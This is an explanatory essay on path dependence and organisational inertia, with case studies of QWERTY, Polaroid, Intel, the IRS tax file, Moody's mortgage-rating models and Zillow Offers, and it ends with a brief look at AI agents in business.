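The permit office would be a second-degree case if nobody could have foreseen that the city would want factories. It would be a third-degree case if the council knew that new engineers would cost less than the factories were worth, and still hired none.

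Only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, in which people take the gains available to them. Liebowitz and Margolis expect it to be rare, since people who are losing money have a reason to look for a better arrangement. They also count the cost of switching, so keeping an old technology is not a mistake if that cost exceeds the gain.

Margolis and Liebowitz's argument is about markets, and it is weaker for organisations. They found no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked in to inferior outcomes, but added that less is known about nonmarket settings (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998). A public agency often has no competitor that could take over its work. The political scientist Paul Pierson, whom Sydow and colleagues discuss, argues that political institutions have weaker means of correcting mistakes than markets do, partly because it is hard to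 tell which action caused which result.

The two sides also mean different things by lock-in. Sydow and colleagues require only potential inefficiency, so they count an organisation as locked in if it made a sensible choice and can no longer abandon it. Liebowitz and Margolis would see no avoidable error in that case. Neither side thinks lock-in is normal, and in 2020 Sydow and colleagues called path dependence "more the exception than the rule".

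### The keyboard

Much of this argument has been about the typewriter. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 so that the typing bars came up from different directions and jammed less often. Remington made about 1,000 of his machines. Employers then bought the QWERTY layout, typists learned it and teachers taught it. August Dvorak's 1932 layout, reportedly 35% faster, never replaced it. The economic historian Paul David (1985) repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard recovered the cost within ten days of starting. If that were true, employers would have ignored a large, easy gain for decades, and QWERTY would be a third-degree case.

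Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. A wartime US Navy study had favoured the Dvorak layout, but critics who obtained the study describe serious flaws in a post archived on Yarchive. The Dvorak and QWERTY typists were not comparable. The Navy also measured the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but averaged the QWERTY group's over the first four and last four days, which would understate the QWERTY group's improvement.

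A more careful test came in 1956. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, the federal General Services Administration asked Earle Strong whether the government should switch to Dvorak. Strong retrained one group of typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside an equally able group who practised on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports a complaint from Dvorak's supporters that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong.

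Dvorak may still have a small advantage. Three ergonomics studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found it 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. If the gain were 5% and retraining took 100 hours, a typist would need about 2,100 hours of typing, roughly a year of full-time work, to recover the time. An employer whose typists often left could reasonably decide against retraining them. QWERTY is therefore a poor example of harmful lock-in, although Sydow and colleagues use it as their extreme case. They also call the Beta videotape format technically superior to VHS, which defeated it, but Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that too.

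The theory doesn't depend on either example. Railway gauges show the same feedback, with less dispute about the engineering. The economic history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more connecting railways use it. Arthur thought Britain's gauge was much too narrow and that the country was stuck with it.

### Can a case study prove it?

According to Sydow and colleagues, a researcher who claims that an organisation is path dependent has to show that it cannot take up a superior alternative, reconstruct the self-reinforcing mechanism, and look for the event that set off that mechanism. They reject the claim if there was no self-reinforcing mechanism.

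The management researchers Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand argued in 2010 that historical case studies cannot establish path dependence. A case study follows the one history that happened, but path dependence also implies that a different early event would have led to a different outcome. Researchers can shuffle the order of the users in Arthur's model and run it again, but they cannot rerun thirty years of a hospital's history. Vergne and Durand still thought the theory was testable, and recommended simulations, experiments and the study of counterfactuals. *Path dependence*, an archived Wikipedia article, credits them with stating the conditions for a test.

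The objection is serious because historical case analysis is the most common method in the research that builds on Sydow and colleagues' article. A researcher who knows how the story ended can nearly always find an early event that seems to explain it. Case studies are better at ruling out path dependence than at establishing it. If the hospital could have replaced its cards in any year at about the same cost, it was not locked in, and its records might show that. Comparing hospitals that began alike but made different early choices would also help, though it would be hard to show that they had been alike.

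In 2020, Sydow and colleagues recommended simulations and experiments for studying how paths begin. They knew of no simulation in which a self-reinforcing mechanism emerges, since in Arthur's models the mechanism is already operating when the first user arrives.

### Do people make paths, or get caught in them?

Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe proposed the idea of path creation in 2001. They argued that entrepreneurs deliberately depart from established ways and build momentum behind something new, using the Post-it note as their example. In 2010, they and Arun Kumaraswamy objected to a view of paths in which outside forces push people from one state to the next.

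Some of the best-known cases support them. VHS won partly because its maker, Matsushita, secured films through an agreement with the main Hollywood studios, which was neither small nor random. Sydow and colleagues had accepted in 2009 that deliberate strategies can start a path. They replied in 2020 that people act in every phase and that a path would fade if employees stopped reproducing it, but that the room for choice shrinks with each phase. They also complained that the Post-it example made almost any innovation a path, and that the word "path" adds little without a self-reinforcing mechanism.

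The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. A firm may plan to make its product the standard, and succeed, without intending to leave its engineers unable to work on anything else twenty years later.

Roy Suddaby and William Foster (2017) objected more broadly that the theory treats history as a brute fact, when people can bring about change by reframing their attitudes to it. Sydow and colleagues agree that people construct these situations socially, but deny that they can escape them just by thinking differently. They compare a locked-in organisation to the glass ceiling, which human behaviour also produces but which the women below it cannot remove by seeing it differently.

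Managers, unlike the buyers in Arthur's market, can order everybody to change at once. Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau (2019), as summarised by Sydow and colleagues, studied this power in a computer simulation of many interacting agents. Formal rules prevailed at first, but their influence faded and self-reinforcement led to lock-in. A steep hierarchy could suppress the process only for a time. The result depends on the rules the researchers gave the agents, and real managers may do better or worse. In the permit office, at least, a council order to start assessing chemical plants would not bring back the engineers.

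## What happened to firms and agencies tied to past choices?

Polaroid, the American company that invented instant photography, hired more engineers, whereas the permit office had lost its own. Polaroid's engineers built the kind of product that was about to replace the company's existing one, but Polaroid still went bankrupt in 2001.

### Polaroid's digital camera

Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied Polaroid's response to digital imaging. Polaroid sold its cameras cheaply and made its profit on film. It began research on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, and by 1989 this work took 42% of its research spending. It had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992 but did not start selling one until 1996, when many rivals were already in the market.

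Polaroid spent two-fifths of its research money on digital technology, but its senior managers would not give up the belief that the profit lay in film, which a digital camera doesn't use. The people hired to run the digital business proposed selling hardware at the margins usual in electronics. One of them recalled executives asking why they should accept a 38% margin when film earned 70%.

The comparison of the two businesses was correct at the time. It is the competency trap from the earlier example, with profit margins in place of unit costs. But film's 70% margin applied to sales that digital cameras were going to take away. If the two businesses had started at the same size, hardware would have earned more once film sales fell by about 46%. Film's margin was also never a good reason to turn down hardware's 38%, because Polaroid could have run both businesses for a while.

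Tripsas and Gavetti conclude that managers' beliefs steer what an organisation searches for, and so determine which capabilities it builds. Senior managers at Polaroid were convinced that long-term research was worthwhile, so they gave the laboratories money and time. They were equally convinced that profits came from film, so nobody built up the low-cost manufacturing and quick product development that consumer electronics requires. In Leonard's terms, the values dimension let the firm acquire new skills and then kept it from using them.

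The evidence comes from a single firm, and some of it is former managers' recollections of arguments they lost. But the dates and the research budget don't depend on memory, and they are enough to rule out simple neglect.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti compares Polaroid and Kodak in the 1990s with American hospital chiefs who now face a shift from payment for each treatment towards payment for patients' health.

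Kodak's story may need the same correction. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, notes that Kodak has become the standard example of an established firm that fails when its industry changes, and that most accounts blame inertia, with the company supposedly underestimating the change and investing too little. Yet a Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, and the company explored digital technology for decades before it filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Failure to foresee the change is therefore a poor summary of what happened at either firm.

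### Newspapers go online

Polaroid invested in the new technology but kept its old way of making money. Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, found the same pattern in American newspapers in the 1990s. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organisation invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses those investments. Most earlier writers had treated inertia as one thing.

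Gilbert (2005) followed several newspapers as they responded to the internet and found that fear affected the two kinds of rigidity in opposite ways. Newspapers spent little on the internet while they saw it as a curiosity, but increased spending quickly once publishers believed it could take their classified advertising. The same fear also made them cautious. Senior managers took decisions away from the people running the websites, experiments became rarer, and staff relied on what the newspaper already had. Many papers therefore spent heavily on websites that copied the printed edition, and the print sales staff sold advertising on them to existing advertisers.

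This explains why a crisis, which many managers hope will force change, often produces so little. If the council threatened to close the permit office, the office might well get a budget for industrial applications. The manager would then probably give the money to the experienced clerks and tell them to take no risks, and they would process an application for a chemical plant the same way they process one for a house extension.

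The newspapers that did better put the online business in a separate unit, usually after bringing in outsiders to help set it up. Separation let managers at the parent company keep seeing the internet as a threat, so they kept funding the new unit, while the unit's own staff treated it as an opportunity. The unit was free to hire its own salespeople, look for different advertisers and publish things that no newspaper would print. Gilbert's explanation is persuasive, but he had few cases, and newspapers that were willing to separate the unit may already have been more open to change.

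According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a research digest from the European business school ESCP, Gilbert's work is particularly influential but has several limitations, and a later team set out to replicate it and extend it to other settings. One limitation is that Gilbert judged how far the new units departed from the newspaper's habits, and a unit can depart from them completely and still not earn enough. Newspaper advertising in the United States has since collapsed, and having a good website did not protect a paper from that loss.

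### Intel and the personal computer

In these cases the old business was in trouble or soon would be. Intel's case is more awkward because the narrowing came with enormous success. Robert Burgelman of Stanford studied Andy Grove's term as chief executive, from 1987 to 1998, which began shortly after the company gave up memory chips for microprocessors. Over those years Intel's revenue rose from about $1.9 billion to about $26 billion.

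Burgelman found that Grove had changed how Intel made strategy. Before Grove, projects from different parts of the company competed for money and engineers, and the strategy was largely whatever came out of that competition, which is close to what Mintzberg called emergent strategy. Grove replaced this with one direction, set at the top and pursued by everybody. This worked extremely well as long as that direction was the personal computer.

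Intel was also constrained by its partners' choices. As The Innovation Show's *Past success can breed complacency and constrain future innovation* summarises Burgelman's argument, computer makers and their suppliers standardised on Intel's x86 design, while Intel's processes, culture and investment became devoted to making faster chips for machines plugged into the wall. Each side's commitment made the other's more valuable, and Burgelman calls the result co-evolutionary lock-in. Intel's case resembles Arthur's market more closely than Polaroid's does, because part of the feedback came from outside the firm, beyond any chief executive's control.

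To see how this affected new ideas, he compared four attempts to build new businesses inside Intel. One was ProShare, a videoconferencing system for personal computers, which appealed to Intel partly because video would need faster processors. Ventures further from the core business had a harder time. Craig Barrett, who succeeded Grove, compared the microprocessor business to the creosote bush, a desert plant that poisons the ground around it so that nothing else can grow.

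It is hard to call this a mistake, because Intel's revenue grew nearly fourteenfold in eleven years and nobody in 1990 could have known that phones would one day need more processors than computers did. It looks like a second-degree case on Liebowitz and Margolis's scale. Burgelman's study has an advantage over most of the others because he published it in 2002, while Intel still dominated its market and several years before smartphones took off. He could not have worked backwards from Intel's later failure to win a large share of smartphone chips.

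### Quality certificates and patents

All of this evidence comes from case studies. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman looked for the same effect in quantitative data by studying ISO 9000, a family of international quality management standards first published in 1987, which thousands of firms adopted at about the same time. To be certified, a firm documents how it works, shows an outside auditor that it follows those procedures, and keeps reducing the variation in its results.

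Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, compared firms' certifications with their patents over 20 years in the paint and photography industries. Photography was moving from chemistry to digital technology, while paint faced no change that large. They measured a patent's novelty by the earlier patents it cited as the work it built on. A patent counted as exploitation if most of its citations led to knowledge the firm had already used, and as exploration if most led to knowledge new to the firm.

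In both industries, firms with more certified processes produced more exploitative patents, and these made up a larger share of their patents. Benner and Tushman argue that practices which reduce variation also affect which innovations a firm selects, favouring small improvements at the expense of more novel ones.

The result is a little weaker than "exploitation crowds out exploration", because exploitation's share of patents can rise whether or not exploration falls. Suppose a firm files six exploitative and four exploratory patents a year. If it moves to nine and three, exploitation's share rises from 60% to 75% and exploration falls. If it moves to eleven and four, the share rises to 73% but exploration stays the same. Certification was also voluntary, so firms that already preferred small improvements may have been quicker to seek it, although following the same firms for 20 years helps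 to separate that preference from the effect of certification.

In *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, a follow-up paper on photography, Benner measured new products instead of patents, a measure closer to what managers would worry about. The paper examines how quickly firms responded to the shift from film to digital cameras. Firms that had adopted more ISO 9000 practices responded less. This evidence comes from only one industry, but it does not depend on how anyone classifies patent citations.

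The firms still had good reasons to seek certificates, since customers often demanded them and fewer defects are worth having. But according to an article in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the advantage is hard to keep once competitors have adopted the same practices, and the firm then needs something else, such as new products. The article notes that even General Electric, the company most closely identified with the quality method Six Sigma, had begun to look for growth in exploratory innovation.

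### A tax file from the 1960s

Public agencies can stay tied to past choices for much longer than firms. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system that dates from the 1960s. Part of it is written in assembly language, which spells out a computer's work almost step by step, and part in COBOL, a business programming language of the same period.

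The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has spent years tracking the attempt to replace the file. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), virtually every IRS application depends on the file's output, directly or indirectly. The IRS uses these systems to collect more than $4.9 trillion a year.

Whenever an IRS team needed taxpayers' data, it connected to the system that already held it, which was a sensible operational choice each time. But each connection added something that any replacement would have to supply correctly from its first day. This is the complementarity effect, and after sixty years it extends to most of the agency. Accounting Today's *IRS dropped plans to modernize some of its outdated systems* reports GAO's finding that about a third of the agency's applications were legacy systems, some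 of them 64 years old. In 2018 GAO also warned of a shortage of staff who could maintain such systems.

The IRS began the current replacement programme in 2009 and had spent $2 billion on it by September 2024. The expected date of completion has moved several times:

| Date | State of the replacement | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | A key intermediate stage, first due in 2014, had slipped to 2023 | 2030 |
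| January 2023 | The IRS had suspended two essential projects and moved their staff to other work | Unknown |
| September 2024 | The IRS was testing a new processing engine | Fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | The IRS had paused all its modernisation programmes | No new date |

Officials decided on the 2023 suspension so that they could use the resources for higher priorities (GAO, *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*), not because of a technical failure.

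In 2024 the IRS was close to switching to the new engine, which it had hoped to use for the 2025 tax filing season. Danny Werfel, then the commissioner, postponed the switch until after the season "out of an abundance of caution", as he told Nextgov/FCW (*IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season*, 2024). The delay could cost up to $70 million, according to a watchdog's report cited in Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). That is about a quarter of the $267 million the IRS spent on the whole replacement in fiscal 2024.

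Werfel's caution is hard to criticise. Ford could shut its factory to change models, but a tax agency cannot skip a filing season. It has to switch systems between seasons, when a fault will do least harm, and a team that misses that gap by a month may wait most of a year for the next one.

More money might not have helped. Congress gave the IRS about $4.8 billion for modernisation in 2022, and later cuts to the agency's funding did not reduce that sum. In fiscal 2024, 16 of the agency's 23 modernisation programmes spent well below their budgets. Together they underspent by $512 million, or 30% of what they had planned. The IRS blamed delayed contracts and unfilled jobs, among other things. Replacing the Individual Master File accounted for $71 million of the shortfall. Dierickx and Cool would have expected something like this, since people who understand sixty-year-old code are hard to find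 quickly.

Of the 190 individual projects the IRS completed in fiscal 2024, 181 were on time, meaning no more than 15 days late. But six months after that year ended, the agency paused everything to reconsider its priorities under a new administration. By June 2025 it had drafted a framework of nine initiatives to replace the 23 programmes, and it promised a new strategic plan by the summer of 2026. GAO urged it to consider how much of the finished work it could still use, which will determine whether the $2 billion contributes to a future system or is a sunk cost.

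In January 2026 the Washington Post's Jacob Bogage reported, in *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*, that the agency was dropping a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe and would instead connect dozens of separate data systems as a shortcut. More than 25,000 employees had left, and six people had led the agency in quick succession. The shortcut may well bring taxpayers quicker answers, but if the new connections rely on the Individual Master File, they will add to the dependence that made it so hard to replace. Some projects have restarted, including the modernisation of call centres, according to FedScoop, citing GAO. The Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* still describes the system that employees use for active tax cases as one that manages data from the master files.

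Other systems depend on the file, which fits the theory of lock-in and probably explains why replacing it was always going to take many years. Lock-in does not explain the interruptions in 2023 and 2025, when managers who could have continued decided to do something else. Because the file still works, replacing it is easy to put off.

The two causes also reinforce each other. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a new commissioner, a new administration or an emergency interrupts a project. A three-year project then has a 73% chance of finishing without interruption, and a fifteen-year project 21%. A high switching cost therefore does harm even when an agency can afford it, because the work takes so many years that somebody is likely to stop it.

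### The firms nobody writes about

Apart from Benner and Tushman's work, these studies begin with an organisation that interested somebody, often because it had failed or was struggling. This creates a problem separate from the dispute over whether a single history can prove path dependence. Suppose that 80 of an industry's 100 firms are deeply committed to their old way of working, and that a fifth of both the committed and the flexible firms fail when the technology changes. A researcher who studies the 20 failures finds deep commitment in 16 of them, or 80%, and may well conclude that it was to blame. But commitment made no difference, because 80% of the survivors were deeply committed too.

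Avoiding this bias requires studying the survivors as well. Benner and Tushman did so in a sense, by comparing firms according to their certificates rather than what happened to them. The IRS case has a similar bias, because auditors have little reason to write year after year about an agency that replaces an old system on time.

Researchers do not agree on the general pattern either. According to the abstract of *Cognition and Capabilities*, a paper on the history of the computer industry, there is "little consensus" on what makes organisations innovative or inert, despite an enormous literature. One tradition expects successful firms, particularly large and complex ones, to become rigid. Another holds that large, professionally managed firms are better at innovation than small ones run by an owner. Both sides can find examples, so examples are a poor way to settle the matter.

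### Fujifilm

Fujifilm, Kodak's Japanese rival, faced the same change at the same time and survived. In 2000, when world demand for colour film peaked, photography brought in most of the company's profit. Ten years later, demand had fallen by more than 90%.

Shigetaka Komori, who became president of Fujifilm in 2000, closed film plants and cut thousands of jobs. He also looked for other uses for its chemists' knowledge. Making film means laying down very thin, very even layers, and Fujifilm used that skill to make protective films for flat screens. Film contains collagen, which is also a main component of skin, and the chemistry that keeps photographs from fading has something in common with the chemistry of ageing skin. In 2007 the company began selling skin creams. A year later, having already dropped "Photo" from its name, it bought a drug maker, Toyama Chemical.

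Polaroid changed its technology but kept its business model, while Fujifilm kept much of its technology and changed its products and customers. If that reading is right, the skills and technical systems in Leonard's framework did not trap these firms. A coating line is a rigidity for a company that believes it sells photographs, but it becomes an asset if the company is willing to sell screens. However, film chemistry had other uses, and many skills do not. For example, the permit office's expertise in house extensions would be worth little to anyone who was not building a house.

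People tell Fujifilm's story because the company succeeded, so it carries the opposite bias to Polaroid's. Kodak had tried something similar much earlier. It bought the drug company Sterling for about $5 billion in 1988, when film was still very profitable, and sold the business off in 1994.

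## Do operations run by algorithms adapt better to change?

Polaroid's executives judged digital cameras by the margins they were used to earning on film. A firm that hands such judgements to a statistical model may adapt faster, because it can give the model new figures every quarter, and rewriting code is usually easier than changing the minds of several hundred people. Moody's, one of the three largest American credit rating agencies, had these advantages when it rated mortgage investments before the financial crisis of 2008. It revised its models more than once but still had to withdraw a large share of its highest ratings.

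### Three models at Moody's

The investments were residential mortgage-backed securities. A bank collects thousands of home loans into a pool and sells claims on the borrowers' repayments in slices, called tranches. Holders of the safest tranche are paid first, and holders of the riskiest absorb the first losses. Moody's graded each tranche from AAA down to C, and investors relied on these grades.

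In *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser (2023) reconstructed how Moody's arrived at these grades. Their main source was the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government and interviewed 19 current or former Moody's employees. They also used a Senate investigation and more than 600 pages of internal documents.

The bank first sent Moody's a "loan tape", a spreadsheet describing every loan in the pool. An analyst ran it through a model, which estimated the pool's losses and the size of the cushion a tranche needed to earn AAA. The analyst then recommended a grade, and a committee of analysts and managers voted on it. Moody's introduced three versions of the model:

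| Introduced | Model | Main data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Original model | Mortgage pools from 1987 to 1992, plus industry figures | Estimated how often loans would default, which an analyst turned into a loss for the pool |
| 2003 | M3 (Moody's Mortgage Metrics) | More than 500,000 large loans to borrowers with good credit | Simulated each loan under 1,250 economic scenarios |
| 2006 | M3 Subprime | About 2 million subprime loans, over ten years | Used M3's economic simulation, with settings for subprime loans |

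When Moody's introduced M3, it said it was "delegating the bulk of the determination" of the AAA cushion to the model. It reasoned that lenders now used similar technology and produced pool after pool of nearly identical loans, so a mostly quantitative model could assess a large share of them. The committees kept some discretion. They treated the new models as tools to use alongside the 1996 one, and until the end of 2006 they still relied mainly on comparing each pool with earlier ones.

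Meanwhile, the loans were changing quickly. Subprime lending grew from $70 billion in 1996 to $520 billion in 2004, and the share of mortgages that required little or no documentation rose from under 2% to more than 27%. Yet few securities were impaired at first. Omidvar and colleagues count 24 impairments in 2004 and 1,504 in 2007.

In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities issued the year before. Three months later it downgraded another 2,506 tranches, worth $33.4 billion. Omidvar and colleagues report that by mid-2008 it had downgraded 83% of its AAA-rated mortgage tranches, but the Commission's report gives that percentage only for securities rated AAA in 2006.

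### How a model changes without adapting

Omidvar and colleagues call this pattern dynamic inertia, in which a routine changes often but its basic assumptions do not. They compare it to a spring that absorbs each pull until it snaps. They identify four mechanisms behind it.

"Bounded retheorisation" means revising a model in small steps when the situation calls for a new theory. For its M3 and M3 Subprime models, Moody's kept the existing link between house prices in each state and the chance of default, and it did not consider a large change in national prices. It treated investment banks' entry into mortgage lending as an opportunity to grow, without asking whether loans from new lenders would perform like the old ones. Omidvar and colleagues also say that Moody's based its subprime loss estimates on prime loans, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 million subprime loans in its data.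 The employee they quote says only that the estimates came from historical performance.

The second mechanism, sedimentation of assumptions, concerns the data that go into the model. Before 2007 Moody's did not think it needed the results of checks on individual loans, because it trusted what the banks sent. It also kept relying on FICO scores, the standard American measure of a person's credit record, after people had learned to raise their scores artificially. A member of a senior credit committee told investigators that the committee never discussed the falling quality of loans. In 2008 the chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, admitted that the data had become less complete and less truthful.

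In "simulation of the unknown future", people rely on a model to learn what may happen. Moody's put new economic figures into its simulation every quarter, but this did not keep it up to date because the figures only set the starting point. After the first two simulated quarters, the simulation worked from its own earlier results, using relationships estimated from past data.

A much cruder rule than Moody's shows the problem. Suppose it forecasts that house price growth each quarter will be 0.8 times growth in the quarter before. After a quarter of 0.5% growth, the rule forecasts about 1.2% over the following year, and after a quarter of 3% growth, about 7.3%. If a bubble produced the 3% growth, the newest data made the forecast less accurate.

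The 1,250 scenarios did not help much, since they all came from the same history, in which prices had fallen in individual states but not across the country. Jay Siegel of Moody's told investigators that the actual fall, which he put at 38%, was more severe than the statistics implied.

The last mechanism is specialised compartmentalisation, in which different experts look after different parts and nobody looks after the whole. At Moody's, mathematicians built the simulation, which Siegel said few people understood. Analysts set many of the subprime model's other values by judgement, committees decided how to use the results, and no one was in charge of the overall design. Roger Stein, who helped develop M3 Subprime, warned in a 2006 email that leaving the prime model and the simulation uncorrected would create more and more inconsistencies. In 2007 he complained that ad hoc rules were producing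 "models that ape analysts' expectations". Stein saw part of the problem, but under this division of work he had no obvious way to get it fixed.

### Who paid for the ratings

A simpler explanation is that the banks that issued the securities also paid Moody's to rate them. An agency with stricter standards risked losing the business to a competitor, so it had a reason not to look too closely.

Some of Omidvar and colleagues' evidence fits this explanation better than their own. In 2007 Moody's acknowledged in an email to Citigroup that its M3 Subprime model had produced less favourable results for a deal than the committee had agreed. People had overridden the algorithm in the customer's favour, and Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches within a year. A chief credit officer testified that success may have led managers merely to make the system "more efficient, more profitable,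 cheaper, more versatile", and he did not mention accuracy.

The witnesses' own interests also matter, because they spoke after the crash and a wrong assumption is less embarrassing to admit than a favour to a paying customer. Their testimony under oath is fairly good evidence of which data went into a model and when, but weaker evidence of why nobody questioned the data.

Payment by issuers can't fully explain the failure, because issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without a failure on this scale. The volume of business had grown enormously, however, so an agency stood to lose more revenue by annoying a customer. The two explanations are also compatible. Fees may explain why few people at Moody's wanted to know whether the loan data were still reliable, while the four mechanisms explain how the firm could avoid finding out even as it spent years improving its models. Comparing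 Moody's with an agency that used similar models but was paid by investors would help to separate the two explanations. Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's as an extreme case, and they concede that blaming the collapse of a whole financial sector on one routine may be simplistic. The case does show that a firm can update its models regularly and still fail to adapt, but how much of the failure was due to the models remains unclear.

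### Zillow Offers

Zillow, the American property website, also relied on models in a housing market that surprised it, but it closed its home-buying business within weeks. It had started the business, Zillow Offers, in 2018 to buy homes directly from owners, renovate them and resell them. According to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, the company launched its Zestimate, an automated estimate of home values, in 2006 and upgraded it in 2021 to react more quickly to market trends.

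Zillow's plan depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. On its third-quarter 2021 earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) told investors it had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold. It made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth.

Zillow's main difficulty was error in its forecast for the whole market, rather than on single homes. If each home's forecast were off by about 10% at random, the average error across the 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the third quarter would be only about 0.1%. But if the market forecast were 5% too high, every home would be overpriced by about 5%, and buying more homes would not reduce the average error. Moody's had a similar problem with its states, where a model that handled local price falls well could still miss a national one.

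Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow sold only 3,032 homes that quarter. In its quarterly results, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It also forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. Many of those were already under contract, so Zillow kept losing money on its summer purchasing decisions after managers knew they were mistakes.

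Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company could have blamed freak events, adjusted its models and carried on, but he thought it would be naive to assume that such events would not recur. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said (Inman, 2021). When managers included the errors they had seen in their plans, they found that a larger Zillow Offers would probably endanger the whole company at some point. Moody's had kept asking how to improve its forecasts, whereas Zillow's managers asked whether anyone could forecast prices well enough for this business and concluded that no one could.

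Zillow reacted quickly, but more slowly than the dates suggest. Its 5.76% profit in the second quarter was also far outside the 2-point target, so its forecasts had already failed by then, though nobody minded because the error raised profit. Zillow bought about 3,800 homes in that quarter, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Makes Progress As It Exits Home-Flipping*, and more than twice as many in the next. When it paused buying in October, it blamed a renovation backlog and limited capacity, as National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports. Two weeks later it gave price forecasting as the main reason for closing. Company filings show when managers announced a problem, but someone inside may have seen it earlier.

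Zillow's exit was expensive but fast. The Real Deal (2022) put the total loss at about $880 million and the average loss on each home sold at about $25,000 before interest. 2,000 people lost their jobs. By February 2022 Zillow had sold or agreed to sell more than 85% of the remaining homes. Zillow Group's *Zillow 3Q22 Shareholders' Letter* (2022) reports that none were left by 30 September 2022, eleven months after the decision to leave.

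One reason is that houses can be sold readily, unlike the trust and special skills that Dierickx and Cool described. Zillow also had $3.2 billion in cash and investments when it decided to close Zillow Offers, and another business that did not depend on it. In the third quarter of 2021, the segment that sells advertising to estate agents earned $130 million before tax, while the segment containing Zillow Offers lost $422 million. Reporting the two separately made the difference easy to see. Zillow Offers brought in about $6 billion of the company's $8.1 billion revenue that year, but according to Fortune (2022), only the division with the advertising business was profitable. Polaroid would have had to give up the product that earned its money, which is a much harder decision.

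Zillow later partnered with Opendoor, which buys homes in the same way, so Zillow could still offer its customers a quick sale without owning the houses.

Zillow also found out about its errors sooner than Moody's did. It resold homes within months and lost its own money on them. A loan that Moody's assessed in 2005 might not go wrong for two years, and the losses then fell mainly on investors. These differences probably explain more of the contrast than the quality of either firm's models does. In both firms, people had to decide whether the basic assumptions had failed.

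### What an organisation stops learning

People can make that decision only if they still understand the work. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, argue that replacing human decisions with machine learning reduces both the variety of routines within an organisation and what people know about causes and context. They expect both changes to worsen the short-sightedness that Levinthal and March described.

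Suppose ten clerks in the invented permit office handle difficult extensions. One visits the site, another phones the neighbours, and a third asks the architect for a new drawing. If site visits lead to fewer complaints, the office can notice and adopt the practice. A model trained on past decisions would treat similar applications alike, so the office would have little to compare. Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a firm with 100 job applicants. Software can pick five in seconds, but it may reject an excellent candidate who does not resemble the people the firm has hired before.

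This argument is theoretical, and variety does not always produce learning. At Moody's, different committee chairs gave different guidance on how much extra cushion a bond needed to move up to AAA, from 10% to a third of its size. These differences seem to have confused staff without teaching them anything. An organisation benefits from variety only if somebody records what each person did and how it turned out. An organisation that uses a model can also create variety on purpose, for example by sending one application in twenty, chosen at random, down a different route. That would be a better experiment than ten clerks following their own habits, though managers would have to accept some worse results in the meantime.

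*Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) adds a problem with maintenance. A machine learning model gradually loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data (model drift), and people then have to repair it. Gerlach and Lange argue that repeated cycles of use and repair can speed up an organisation's loss of knowledge. Older software that follows fixed rules at least preserves the knowledge written into it. Their argument is theoretical too, but it is consistent with the experiment in which people forgot procedures they had stopped practising. If they are right, firms would still need repairs but have fewer people able to judge them.

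### From fixed models to AI agents

Moody's and Zillow used models that turn set inputs into numbers. The AI agents of 2026 are built on large language models and can read documents, use software and carry out tasks with many steps. Balasubramanian says his research did not consider generative AI, and he accepts that the new tools may capture human knowledge better. None of this research tested such agents, so any conclusion about them is an inference from how they work.

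Agents should make some of Moody's mistakes easier to avoid. M3 used the columns of a loan tape, while an agent could read the loan files and flag a borrower's stated income that looks implausible. A language model has also learned from accounts of the Great Depression, so it can describe a national fall in house prices even if the firm's own data contains none. But M3 failed to judge how likely such a fall was, which is harder than describing one.

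Instructions in ordinary language are easier to revise than a statistical model, so a firm should find it easier to replace an outdated assumption. It should also find it easier to add one exception after another, as Moody's analysts did, until nobody knows what the instructions do as a whole. AI agents could lessen or worsen the loss of variety. An agent can propose ten approaches to the same case if asked, but a firm that uses one agent with one set of instructions for every case will have less variety than a roomful of clerks. Zillow could close its home-buying business partly because the rest of the company did not depend on it, which may not be true of a firm that has built most of its work around AI agents.

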